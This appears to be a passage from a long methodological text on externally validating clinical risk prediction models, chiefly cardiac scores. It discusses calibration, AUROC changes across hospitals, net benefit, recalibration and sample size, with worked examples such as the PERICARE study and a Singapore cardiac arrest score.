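Van Calster and colleagues point out that stricter measurement at the new hospital can make a model perform worse. Random error in the development data makes a predictor look weaker than it is, so its β is too small for a hospital that measures it more precisely, and the predictions there stay too close to the average. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that differences in measurement between testing and use substantially affected the accuracy of prognostic models.

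A score can do worse in another hospital when researchers there define or find the outcome differently. The two chest-pain studies from Singapore General Hospital defined adverse events so differently that one found a rate eight times as high as the other. A score built to predict one outcome would give badly wrong risks for the other.

Even when hospitals define events the same way, they detect different shares of them. Ong and colleagues checked other hospitals' records for events. A hospital that cannot do this might miss a quarter of them, which would give a perfect score an O:E ratio of 0.75. A more sensitive troponin assay raises the ratio, because it detects small heart attacks that an older one would miss.

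A score predicts what happens to patients under the care received by those in the data used to build it, so it can do worse where doctors treat patients differently. Wessler and colleagues give the example of a model built on heart attack patients who received clot-dissolving drugs and tested on patients whose arteries doctors opened with a balloon or stent. There is no reason to expect the same risks in both groups.

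EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows how large the effect can be. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. By the end of that period, the average predicted risk was 7.6% but only 2.8% of patients died, an O:E ratio of 0.37. Better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare probably explain much of the gap. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the overprediction. This change happened over time, but differences in standards of care could produce a similar gap between two hospitals.

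A missing test result can mean different things at different hospitals. Doctors order tests for reasons that often don't appear in the data. Suppose a hospital measures troponin only in the half of its chest-pain patients that doctors are more worried about. Of these, 10% have a heart attack, compared with 1% of the others. A model trained there can correctly use a missing troponin result as a sign of low risk. But at a hospital with similar patients, where results are missing only because the laboratory closes at night, the untested patients have the average risk of 5.5%. The model still puts their risk at 1%, which supports sending them home.

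Medical histories have the same problem. Iftikhar treated chronic conditions as absent when the record didn't mention them, as studies of electronic records often do. This makes patients look healthier at hospitals that keep poor records.

A score can underestimate risk at a hospital where the event is more common. Suppose that 10% of chest-pain patients at the original hospital are having a heart attack, compared with 30% at a specialist centre, and that heart attacks look the same in both places. The odds of a heart attack before any test are then 3.9 times as high at the centre. A patient there whose score gives a 1% risk has an actual risk of almost 4%, which is too high for most emergency physicians to accept.

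If the event is more common at another hospital only because the patients there are older, and the score includes age, the stated risks can still be right. They become wrong when the event is more common for a reason the score doesn't include. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a coronary heart disease model by Wilson and colleagues that overestimates risk by substantially different amounts in different settings.

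### What happened when researchers tested published models

Wessler and colleagues looked for every external validation, up to March 2017, of 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models. They found 2,030, but 807 of the models (58%) had none, while one version of EuroSCORE had 94.

They measured the change in discrimination relative to chance:

change = (new AUROC − original AUROC) ÷ (original AUROC − 0.5) × 100%

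A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 is a change of −17%, because the model has lost a sixth of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. A fall to 0.5 would be −100%. The median change was −11.1%.

Clinicians also judged how similar the new patients were to the original ones, using factors such as recruitment setting, the treatments of the time and length of follow-up. The last column shows what the 2012 Singapore score's AUROC of 0.781 would become after each median change.

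| New patients | Validations | Median change | Range of the middle half | Singapore AUROC would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% | 0.77 |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% | 0.76 |
| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% | 0.73 |

The paper counts 795 validations in which discrimination was lower than at development and 352 in which it was unchanged or higher, so it fell in 69% of the 1,147 that allow a comparison. The abstract gives 81% of the validations with an AUROC, which is almost certainly too high. That figure seems to count validations with no original AUROC as falls. It also conflicts with the paper's own quartiles, because at least a quarter of the changes were +2.7% or better, which would be impossible if only 19% of validations showed no change or an improvement.

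A larger development dataset may not prevent this drop in performance. Wessler and colleagues found no clear association between events per variable at development and how much discrimination a model lost. Most of these models had plenty of events, typically more than 16 for each variable they kept, so the result is only weak evidence about very small datasets, where overfitting adds to the loss. It does suggest that differences between hospitals matter more once a dataset is reasonably large.

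The logistic EuroSCORE's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 validations, with a median of 0.75. Chance explains part of this range, because the median validation in the review had only 68 events. If every validation had been that size and the true AUROC were always 0.75, 94 results would still be expected to range from about 0.66 to 0.84 under the Hanley-McNeil formula. The rest of the variation must come from smaller studies or real differences between settings, so one good result is weak evidence that a model will perform well at another hospital.

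Published summaries can't show whether a score does worse because the case mix differs or because the predictors relate differently to the outcome. That takes individual patients' records. *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) used such records from 17 clinical trials. Of 674 models for acute coronary syndrome, heart failure and prevention in healthy people, only 104 could be matched to a trial, which gave 158 validations. The most common reason a model couldn't be matched was that the trial had not recorded the right variables.

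For each one, they calculated the AUROC the model would have in the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. This expected AUROC depends only on how spread out the predictions are. In the toy example, it would be 0.69 at the hospital with a different mix, the same as the actual AUROC. At the hospital with better care, the expected AUROC would be 0.84 and the actual one 0.78. That gap would show that the relation had changed.

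| Median results | AUROC at development | AUROC expected from the new case mix | Actual AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All validations | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Related patients | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Distantly related patients | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Acute coronary syndrome models | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the overall fall to a narrower case mix. Van Calster and colleagues, citing the same study, put it at a third, but they seem to have used the part of the fall that case mix doesn't explain. Case mix accounts for the drop from 0.76 to 0.68, which is two thirds of the total fall by these medians. For acute coronary syndrome, the condition closest to the Singapore studies, case mix explains nearly all of the fall.

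The fall in AUROC would probably be smaller in hospitals, which admit a wider range of patients than trials do. The calibration is more worrying, because a new case mix alone would leave the slope of a correct model at 1. The median slope of 0.64 therefore points to overfitting, a changed relation between predictors and outcome, or both.

Poor calibration could also lead to bad decisions. Gulati and colleagues calculated the net benefit of 132 of the validated models at thresholds from half the event rate to twice the event rate. For 91% of them, using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one at one or more thresholds in that range. They accept that this is a harsh test, because a model can fail it at a threshold that no doctor would use. At a threshold equal to the event rate, only 8% of the models were worse than one of those defaults. The danger is greater when a hospital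 wants to pick out very low-risk patients to send home, which is what many chest-pain scores are for.

### Reviews of machine-learning scores

The evidence from Wessler and Gulati comes mostly from regression models, and machine-learning scores have had far fewer tests. By July 2021, researchers had described 486 AI models for predicting cardiovascular disease in 79 papers, and no independent team had validated any of them. The only external validations were the developers' own, reported in the same papers as the models. The papers gave too little detail for anyone else to validate 212 of the models.

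*Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of emergency patients, most of which predicted or diagnosed heart attacks or other cardiac events. Machine learning beat existing risk scores in every study that compared them. However, 16 of the 23 studies used data from a single site, 14 had fewer than 1,000 patients, and only three had both a low risk of bias and few concerns about applicability.

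That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the comparisons gave the new model an advantage. Its developers tested it on patients from the hospital where they had trained it, while scores such as HEART and TIMI were developed elsewhere. The 2012 comparison with MEWS in Singapore has the same weakness. A fair comparison would test both scores at a hospital where neither was developed.

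One Taiwanese hospital group tested its heart attack model at other hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.822 at the group's three hospitals in southern Taiwan and 0.63 at three hospitals in the north, a change of −60% on Wessler's scale. The researchers still considered the model acceptable as a preliminary decision aid. That seems generous, since at the northern hospitals it would rank a patient who had a heart attack below one who didn't in more than a third of pairs.

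Research on sudden cardiac death has the highest reported accuracy but relies on some of the weakest data. *Machine learning of electrophysiological signals for the prediction of ventricular arrhythmias* (Kolk, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 46 studies, 36 of which used small public datasets compiled for testing algorithms. The pooled AUROC was 0.919 (95% interval 0.867 to 0.952) for models from these datasets. It was 0.856 for five models that used clinical data to predict events within 72 hours, including the 2012 Singapore score.

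There are several reasons not to trust the 0.919:

- Most of the 36 studies used the same two datasets, with 23 patients who had a dangerous arrhythmia and 18 people without significant arrhythmias, aged 20 to 50. Telling these groups apart is much easier than picking out the few patients in an emergency department who will have an arrest.
- The patients' ECGs had 250 readings a second and the healthy people's had 128. A model could partly be recognising the recorder.
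- To avoid counting the same people twice, Kolk and colleagues pooled only the best model from each dataset or combination of datasets. This was a sensible way to handle the overlap, but it selects for luck.
- None of the 36 studies reported an external validation, and 24 had a high risk of bias.

Newer work has not fixed this. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of models for tears in the body's main artery, rated all 40 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias. Only seven included external validation, all with small groups of patients. More than 60% selected predictors or filled in missing values before splitting the data, which can leak information from the test set into training. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) found that models with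 a high risk of bias were worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

### Scores that kept their accuracy, and missing results

Some machine-learning scores have done well in new places. Stewart and colleagues describe a neural network for acute coronary syndrome, published in 2005, that used 13 predictors. Its AUROC was 0.93 at a second hospital and 0.95 at a third. They also describe a 2019 heart attack score based on age, sex and repeated troponin tests. In a study of 11,011 patients, an international team trained the score on two groups and tested it on seven others, where its AUROC was 0.963.

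The troponin score had an unusual advantage because its predictor is closely linked to the outcome in every hospital. Damaged heart muscle releases troponin, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. A score that predicts cardiac arrest from heart rate variability lacks this close link between predictor and outcome.

Iftikhar's model has a harder task because it predicts future events. It was trained on 4,812 patients in the United Arab Emirates and tested without adjustment on 3,406 in the American database, who were older and sicker. The AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for heart attacks, strokes and related events, and from 0.85 to 0.82 for major bleeding. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, these are falls of about 8% and 9%, close to the median for related patients in Wessler's review. However, the study matched the outcome codes in the two datasets, removing a difference that would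 remain if hospitals used the model in practice.

It is hard to know how typical these successes are, because researchers and journals may be less likely to publish failures. Kolk and colleagues checked the sudden-death studies for signs of this bias using the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive prediction in people with and without the event. If small studies with poor results are missing, the small studies that were published cluster on the favourable side of the average. The trim-and-fill method estimates what the missing studies would have shown.

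For the models from small public datasets, the correction for missing studies estimated that four were missing and reduced the odds ratio from 282 to 67. This is roughly equivalent to sensitivity and specificity each falling from 94% to 89%. For the short-term models from clinical data, the odds ratio fell from 21 to 14. Both corrections lowered the odds ratio, but they are very rough because the analyses included only seven and five models, respectively.

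Wessler and colleagues found that validations in the same paper as the original model had results 9.8 percentage points better, on their scale, than validations by unconnected researchers in later papers. After they allowed for other differences, such as how similar the patients were, the gap was 5.5 points and could have been due to chance. Van Calster and colleagues think journals may make matters worse by requiring an external validation in every paper on a new model, since developers with several datasets can report the one that gives a good result.

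The models that get tested also tend to come from larger studies. In Wessler's review, validated models came from studies with a median of 198 events, compared with 144 for the rest. If small studies produce less reliable models, the 58% that nobody has tested would probably do worse in new hospitals than the published results suggest.

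## How to test a score at another hospital

Researchers testing a score at another hospital have to use the model exactly as its developers left it, because refitting it to the new patients would produce a different model.

### Planning the test

The developers first have to freeze every step between the raw measurements and the predicted risk. For a logistic regression, that means one equation and a rule for missing values. The 2012 Singapore score has more parts: the range for rescaling each measurement, the two cluster centres, all the support vector machines, and the software that finds the heartbeats. If a second hospital rescaled blood pressure using the lowest and highest values among its own patients, a patient could get a different score there than in Singapore.

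The developers would also have to convert the Singapore score into a risk. The simplest way would be to fit a logistic regression to the original 925 patients with the score as its only predictor, then freeze that equation along with everything else.

Next, researchers should write down which patients the score is for and what staff will do when the risk is high. The risk threshold for acting depends on both, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) advises choosing it before the analysis, with help from clinicians and patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Among people with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart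 attack per 100 and causes one side effect per 100, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

The test patients should resemble the people who will get the score in practice, but many studies use whatever data are easy to obtain. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how well a model works in anyone older or younger.

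*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, recommends matching the test to the planned use. A hospital that wants a score only for itself can test it on its own later patients, while a score for many hospitals needs tests at several. A test on later patients at the same hospital shows whether the score still works after a few years of changes in patients and care. A test at a similar hospital shows whether it works outside the hospital that built it. Moving the score to another kind of setting, such as from an emergency department to a general practice, is usually the hardest test because the patients differ most.

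A study from Thailand shows why the choice of patients matters even when a model is tested at the same hospital. In *Performance of CAC-prob in predicting coronary artery calcium score*, Wongyikul, Phinyo and colleagues (2025) tested a model that estimates how likely a CT scan is to find calcium in a patient's coronary arteries. Its developers built it on 360 patients scanned at a hospital in Chiang Mai between 2012 and 2018, and the test used 329 patients scanned there between 2019 and 2022. More of the newer patients had a high calcium score (46%, compared with 31% before), but the model ranked them almost as well, with a C-index of 0.78 compared with 0.81. Wongyikul and colleagues conclude that the findings support routine use. However, doctors would use the model to decide whom to scan, and everyone in the test had already had a scan. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well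 the model works for patients doctors currently choose not to scan.

### How many patients the test needs

Small tests can be misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests.

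The usual rule of thumb is to validate a score on a sample with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes.

A simple approximation shows what those numbers achieve. If O is the number of events and φ is the event rate, the standard error of the O:E ratio on the log scale is

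SE(ln O:E) = √((1 − φ) ÷ O)

When the event is rare, the standard error of ln(O:E) is close to 1/√O, so the 95% interval for O:E is roughly O:E × (1 ± 1.96/√O).

| Events | Approximate margin for O:E | Patients needed at the Singapore event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±39% | 540 |
| 43 | ±30% | 925 |
| 100 | ±20% | 2,150 |
| 200 | ±14% | 4,300 |
| 400 | ±10% | 8,600 |

A test with 100 events can detect a score that predicts half as many events as occur, but it could easily miss one that predicts 15% too few.

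Riley and colleagues recommend calculating separately how many patients a test needs to estimate the O:E ratio, the calibration slope, the AUROC and, if the score will guide decisions, net benefit. The largest of these numbers is the minimum sample size. Their free program, pmvalsampsize, does most of this in one line of code. Users have to supply the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the likely spread of predicted risks. The spread is the hardest to guess, and a narrower one usually means the test needs more patients.

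Their worked example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will get worse, which happened to 43% of them. Estimating the AUROC to within 0.05 would take 347 patients, estimating the O:E ratio to within 0.11 would take 423, and estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 would take 949, with 408 events. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the study should recruit 999. Anyone who copies the printed command should check it first, because it sets the width of the O:E interval to 0.12 instead of the 0.22 given in the text. This error would raise the O:E requirement to about 1,400 patients.

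For the 2012 Singapore score, the slope again needs the largest sample. If the score's AUROC is 0.781 and its log-odds follow a bell curve both in patients who have an arrest and in those who don't, estimating the AUROC with a margin of error of 0.05 takes about 118 arrests by the Hanley-McNeil formula. Estimating the slope with a margin of error of 0.15 takes about 177 arrests, or 3,800 patients, four times as many as in the study that produced the score. Riley and colleagues regard the bell-curve assumption as a last resort, so a hospital with pilot data should use those data instead.

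A test can look large enough when it isn't if researchers leave the calibration slope out of the sample size calculation. Wongyikul and colleagues calculated sample sizes only for the O:E ratio and the AUROC. The confidence interval for one of their two calibration slopes ran from 0.95 to 1.63, more than twice as wide as the usual target.

### Applying the model unchanged

Researchers then run the frozen model on every patient in the dataset and report the AUROC, the O:E ratio and the calibration slope, each with a confidence interval. They should also draw a calibration curve, which plots observed risk against predicted risk across the whole range.

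Riley and colleagues show why the curve is necessary. They built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 2,188 American patients in the GUSTO-I trial, 135 of whom died, and tested it on the trial's other 38,642 patients. The curve showed that the model overestimated risk in patients with predictions above about 20%, and the slope was only 0.72, although the AUROC (0.81) and O:E ratio (1.01) looked excellent. Many studies plot only ten points, one for each tenth of the patients. Such a plot would have hidden most of the problem here, because nine of the ten points fell below 20%.

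The error would do little harm if doctors used a threshold between 5% and 10%, where the predictions were accurate.

The paper gives the interval for the O:E ratio as 1.01 to 1.02, which is too narrow to be right. The test included 2,716 deaths, so the margin should be about 4%, giving an interval from 0.97 to 1.05.

### Ten algorithms in two Istanbul hospitals

The PERICARE study, reported in *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* (Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues, 2026), is a good example of a test between hospitals because it compared many models with simple scores and published all the results. The study included patients who had a heart assessment before non-cardiac surgery. The outcome to predict was MACE within 30 days of surgery, with MACE defined as death, cardiac arrest, a heart attack or unstable angina, stroke, or new or worsening heart failure.

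Researchers developed the models on 707 patients from Cam and Sakura hospital, 27 of whom had an event, and tested them on 378 patients from Siyami Ersek hospital, 38 of whom had one. They first tried about 20 predictors, but the coefficients were unstable, so they cut the list to nine before the external test. Those nine predictors required 15 parameters, still far too many for 27 events. Assuming an R² of 15% of its maximum, the shrinkage formula gives a minimum of about 3,200 patients to develop a 15-parameter model.

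The ten algorithms were three penalised regressions (ridge, lasso and elastic net), a linear support vector machine, five methods that combine decision trees, and naive Bayes, which treats the predictors as unrelated to one another among patients with the same outcome. To limit overfitting, the team fixed the settings of nine algorithms in advance and tuned only the ridge regression. It also derived the rules for filling in missing values from the first hospital's data and applied them unchanged at the second.

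For comparison, the team tested three existing scores on the same patients: AUB-HAS2, the Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI) and the ASA class. AUB-HAS2 gives points for age, anaemia, heart disease, heart symptoms, emergency surgery and surgery on blood vessels. The ASA class is an anaesthetist's rating of general health. The team converted each score into a risk by fitting a one-variable logistic regression at the first hospital. The same method would work for the Singapore score.

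The table gives the results at the second hospital. The values for flagging everyone are calculated from the 38 events.

| | AUROC | O:E | Calibration slope | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.738 | 2.03 | 2.14 | 0.068 | 0.000 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.707 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Random forest | 0.701 | 1.64 | 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| XGBoost | 0.697 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
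| Histogram gradient boosting | 0.694 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Lasso | 0.685 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.684 | 1.78 | 0.79 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| Ridge | 0.683 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Elastic net | 0.677 | 2.27 | 0.96 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| AdaBoost | 0.669 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| AUB-HAS2 | 0.690 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| ASA class | 0.644 | 2.72 | 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
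| RCRI | 0.583 | 2.96 | 0.88 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Flagging everyone | | | | 0.053 | 0.001 |

Naive Bayes had the highest AUROC, but it predicted no risk above 7.2% at a hospital where 10% of patients had an event. Its slope of 2.14 means its predictions were much too close together. A rough calculation from the slope and the O:E ratio suggests that patients with a predicted risk of 7.2% had a real risk of about 20%.

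None of the algorithms had a significantly higher AUROC than AUB-HAS2, but 38 events are too few to show that they were no better. Naive Bayes was ahead by 0.048 (P = 0.235), so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. Its lead may also be partly luck, since it was the best of ten algorithms. These results don't justify replacing a score that a doctor can add up by hand.

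Every model and score underestimated risk. Patients at the second hospital were older (median age 72, compared with 65) and more of them had emergency surgery (49%, compared with 16%). The models could allow for age, which was one of their nine predictors, but not for emergency surgery, although 55% of patients who had an event were emergency cases, compared with 26% of those who had none. AUB-HAS2 includes emergency surgery, which may be why its O:E ratio was the closest to 1.

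### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit shows whether a hospital would make better decisions with a model than without one. It counts the events the model catches and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients above the threshold who have the event, FP is the number above it who do not, n is the total number of patients and t is the threshold. A threshold of 5% means a doctor would accept 19 false alarms to catch one event, so each false alarm offsets 1/19 of a caught event.

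Any model has to do better than both flagging everyone and flagging no one. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero. If the second hospital flagged everyone, it would catch all 38 events and raise 340 false alarms. At a 5% threshold, each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a caught event, so 340 of them cancel 17.9 events. The net benefit is (38 − 17.9) ÷ 378, or about 0.053, which is as good as catching 20 events with no false alarms.

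At the 5% threshold, only naive Bayes did better than flagging every patient, with a net benefit of 0.068 against 0.053. That difference is equivalent to sparing 28 of every 100 patients an unnecessary check without missing any more events, but six more missed events would have erased it. Erdoğan and colleagues say the random forest performed well and cite its net benefit of 0.050 at this threshold, but the hospital would have done slightly better by flagging everyone.

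At a 10% threshold, each false alarm cancels 1/9 of a correctly flagged event, so flagging everyone has a net benefit of (38 − 37.8) ÷ 378, or about 0.001. Most of the algorithms beat this. Histogram gradient boosting did best with 0.027, the same as catching ten events with no false alarms. Naive Bayes scored zero because it put nobody above 10% and so flagged no one. The best model at one threshold was therefore useless at the other, and a hospital would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept before choosing between them.

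A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each model, one for flagging every patient and one for flagging none. Readers should look only at thresholds that doctors might reasonably use, and prefer the strategy with the highest line there. Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance doesn't matter much for this choice. If one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, you should take the faster one even if the difference isn't significant. This seems right when both options are already available and cost the same. A hospital that would have to buy and install a model has more reason to wait for better evidence, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

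### Recalibrating the intercept

Most of the PERICARE models did worse than flagging every patient at the 5% risk threshold, probably because they underestimated risk and missed patients whose actual risk was above 5%. A well-calibrated model would not do worse on average, because the patients it didn't flag would have actual risks below 5%.

The smallest correction is to add the same number to every patient's log-odds, which changes only the intercept of the model. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes the standard method. Researchers fit a logistic regression to the new patients in which the original log-odds has a fixed coefficient of 1, so that the computer estimates only the constant a:

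logit(πᵢ) = a + LPᵢ

The published O:E ratio is enough for an approximation. For gradient boosting it was 1.79, so the average predicted risk must have been 10.1% ÷ 1.79, or 5.6%. Then

a ≈ ln(0.101/0.899) − ln(0.056/0.944) ≈ 0.63

Adding 0.63 to the log-odds multiplies every patient's odds by about 1.9. An original risk of 4% becomes about 7%, and 10% becomes about 17%. A patient with an original risk of 2.7% now reaches the 5% threshold. The exact value of a would be slightly higher, because the approximation treats all patients as if they had the average risk.

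The uncertainty from 38 events matters much more. The margin for the O:E ratio is about 32%, so the true ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.4. The patient with a stated risk of 4% could then have a corrected risk from 5% to 10%.

Some researchers adjust the intercept using only the event rates at the two hospitals, without using the model's predictions. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* subtracts the log-odds of the old rate from the intercept and adds the log-odds of the new one, but warns that the assumptions behind this may not hold. They would not hold in PERICARE, where the event rate was 3.8% at the first hospital and 10.1% at the second. The correction would add 1.03 to the intercept, turning a 4% risk into more than 10%. This is too much because the model already predicted higher risks for the older patients at the second hospital.

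Changing the intercept does not change the AUROC or the calibration slope. In *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk*, a Dutch team tested a model that predicts pneumonia after serious injury. The average predicted risk was 6.4%, but the observed risk was 10.6%. A new intercept corrected the average, but the slope stayed at about 0.61, so the high risks were still too high relative to the low ones. Gradient boosting, with a slope of 0.99, is a better candidate for this correction than naive Bayes, which would also need a new slope.

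Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* against making any such correction before finding out why the predicted risks are wrong. They imagine a cancer model that performs poorly at a second hospital because its pathologists grade tumours differently. If that hospital is about to adopt the usual grading method, recalibrating the model would make its future predictions worse.

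Their advice fits PERICARE well. If the models underestimated risk mainly because they ignored emergency surgery, adding 0.63 to everyone's log-odds would make the average predicted risk match the observed rate, but the predictions would still be too low for emergency patients and would be too high for patients having planned operations. Adding emergency surgery to the model would be better, but that means developing a new version and testing it again.

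Even a simple recalibration has to be tested on new patients. In the patients used to recalibrate the score, the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) will be exactly 1 however good or bad the model is, so it does not show that the correction worked.

### What one test can prove

A third hospital in Istanbul could not tell from PERICARE whether gradient boosting would underestimate risk there too. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues argue that every test has this limitation, because it covers one group of patients in one place and period. Even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next one.

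Collins and colleagues also reject the common practice of calling a validation successful when the new confidence interval includes the original AUROC. This criterion is weak because small studies have wider intervals and so meet it more easily. In PERICARE, the interval for gradient boosting ran from 0.62 to 0.78, which would include almost any AUROC likely to be reported for a cardiac model. They add that people may mistake the word "validated" for approval to use a model on patients.

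Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own past patients before using it, then run it for a while without showing staff the results, and repeat the tests for as long as it is in use. They think a model that works equally well everywhere is an unrealistic goal, especially if it uses information about how a hospital operates. For example, they would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

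There is good evidence that models can depend on such information. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex and other personal characteristics. It fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance, when they also matched patients on details such as the scanner and how urgent the request was. A test at another hospital with the same scanners and habits might not have exposed the model's dependence on these details.

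The main objection to local testing is that most hospitals are too small for it. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Running a separate study of a sepsis model in each would cost too much and take too long. The same is true of cardiac arrest scores. The Singapore team recorded 43 arrests in two years, so collecting 100 at that rate would take more than four years, and by then patients and treatments might have changed.

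Swaminathan and colleagues argue that knowing why a model fails is more useful than knowing where. For example, one model for predicting atrial fibrillation underestimated risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital because its developers had built it on data from the general public, whose risk is lower. Other hospitals that treat stroke patients can use that explanation without repeating the study. But researchers must have identified the cause correctly, which is difficult when the hospitals differ in several ways.

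Repeating the test after a hospital starts using a score can give misleading results, because the score changes how patients are treated. Suppose patients with an 8% risk of cardiac arrest get a monitored bed, and the monitoring prevents half of the arrests. The next local test would find an arrest rate of 4%, and the score would appear to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrated the score and kept a 5% threshold for monitoring, it would stop monitoring the patients whom monitoring had helped. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 paper on predictive AI, notes that testing a tool after deployment is difficult and calls external validation essential for any tool intended for use outside the setting where it was developed.

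The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The first local test that Youssef and colleagues propose is itself an external validation, unless the hospital helped to develop the model, and Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use. They disagree about whether tests at other hospitals are still worth doing. Such tests seem worthwhile because they show how much a model's performance varies, and Riley and colleagues reasonably argue that a model with good results in many different settings is more likely to work in an untested one. A hospital choosing between two scores would want to see those results before spending money on a local test of either.

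A large hospital can then check the score properly on its own patients. A small one could pool its data with similar hospitals and use its own events to look for serious errors. With 25 events, it would probably notice a score that predicted only half as many events as occurred, but not one that predicted 20% too few.

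## What can be done when only a small dataset exists

A hospital with only a few dozen events can still have good reasons to use its own data. The condition may be so rare that no hospital has seen many cases, or the score may use a new measurement that existing records don't include. Hospitals rarely store heart rate variability, for example, so the Singapore team had to record it themselves.

Some populations also have few models of their own. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use. Of these, 23 came from North America, 20 from Asia, 11 from Europe, 2 from South America and none from Africa.

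Local patients also most closely resemble the people the hospital will treat, so their data are particularly good for estimating the average level of risk. In the earlier calculation, the log-odds for identical patients at two random hospitals typically differed by 0.57. With ten local arrests, a hospital could estimate its own level with a standard error of about 0.32, which would be more accurate than an estimate based on thousands of patients elsewhere. But ten arrests are far too few to estimate how much each of 25 measurements matters. A small dataset is therefore usually most useful for correcting or extending the results of larger studies.

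### Fewer predictors, chosen in advance

If a hospital has to build its own model, the simplest precaution is to use few predictors. The 925 Singapore patients were enough for about five parameters, according to the shrinkage formula. Clinicians would have to choose those five from earlier research, because any measurement that developers tested against the outcomes would also count toward the limit.

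Developers can also combine overlapping measurements, for example by reducing the sixteen measures of heart rate variability to one or two summary measures. This does not use up any of the information about arrests if they do it without looking at the outcomes.

The pre-eclampsia simulation by Riley and colleagues shows how much useless predictors can harm a model. With 75 women and only the real predictors, Bayesian ridge regression had a 0.68 chance of keeping at least 90% of the best achievable net benefit. Adding ten pure-noise predictors cut that chance to 0.14 and lowered the average net benefit from 0.37 to 0.34, below the 0.36 from treating every woman as high risk.

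A short list of predictors can leave out an important one, and it can't reveal one that nobody expected. Even with a short list, 43 arrests are too few to estimate individual risks precisely.

### Penalties and outside information

The same simulation showed that a small sample gives a poor estimate of how strong a penalty should be. Bayesian methods handle this better because they average over many plausible strengths. With 75 women, Bayesian ridge regression had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for ordinary regression. But its calibration slope still varied widely, with 95% of slopes between 0.35 and 4.02.

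Firth regression, another penalised method, keeps the coefficients finite even when a predictor perfectly separates patients with and without the event. In Ebrahim's simulations with 200 patients and about 20 events, its median calibration slope was only 0.72 to 0.75.

All these methods assume only that most effects are small. A Bayesian model can also use results from earlier studies. Suppose those studies put the β for an ECG sign at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2, while the hospital's own data give 1.2, with a standard error of 0.5. Weighting each estimate by 1/SE² gives

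β = (25 × 0.4 + 4 × 1.2) ÷ (25 + 4) ≈ 0.51

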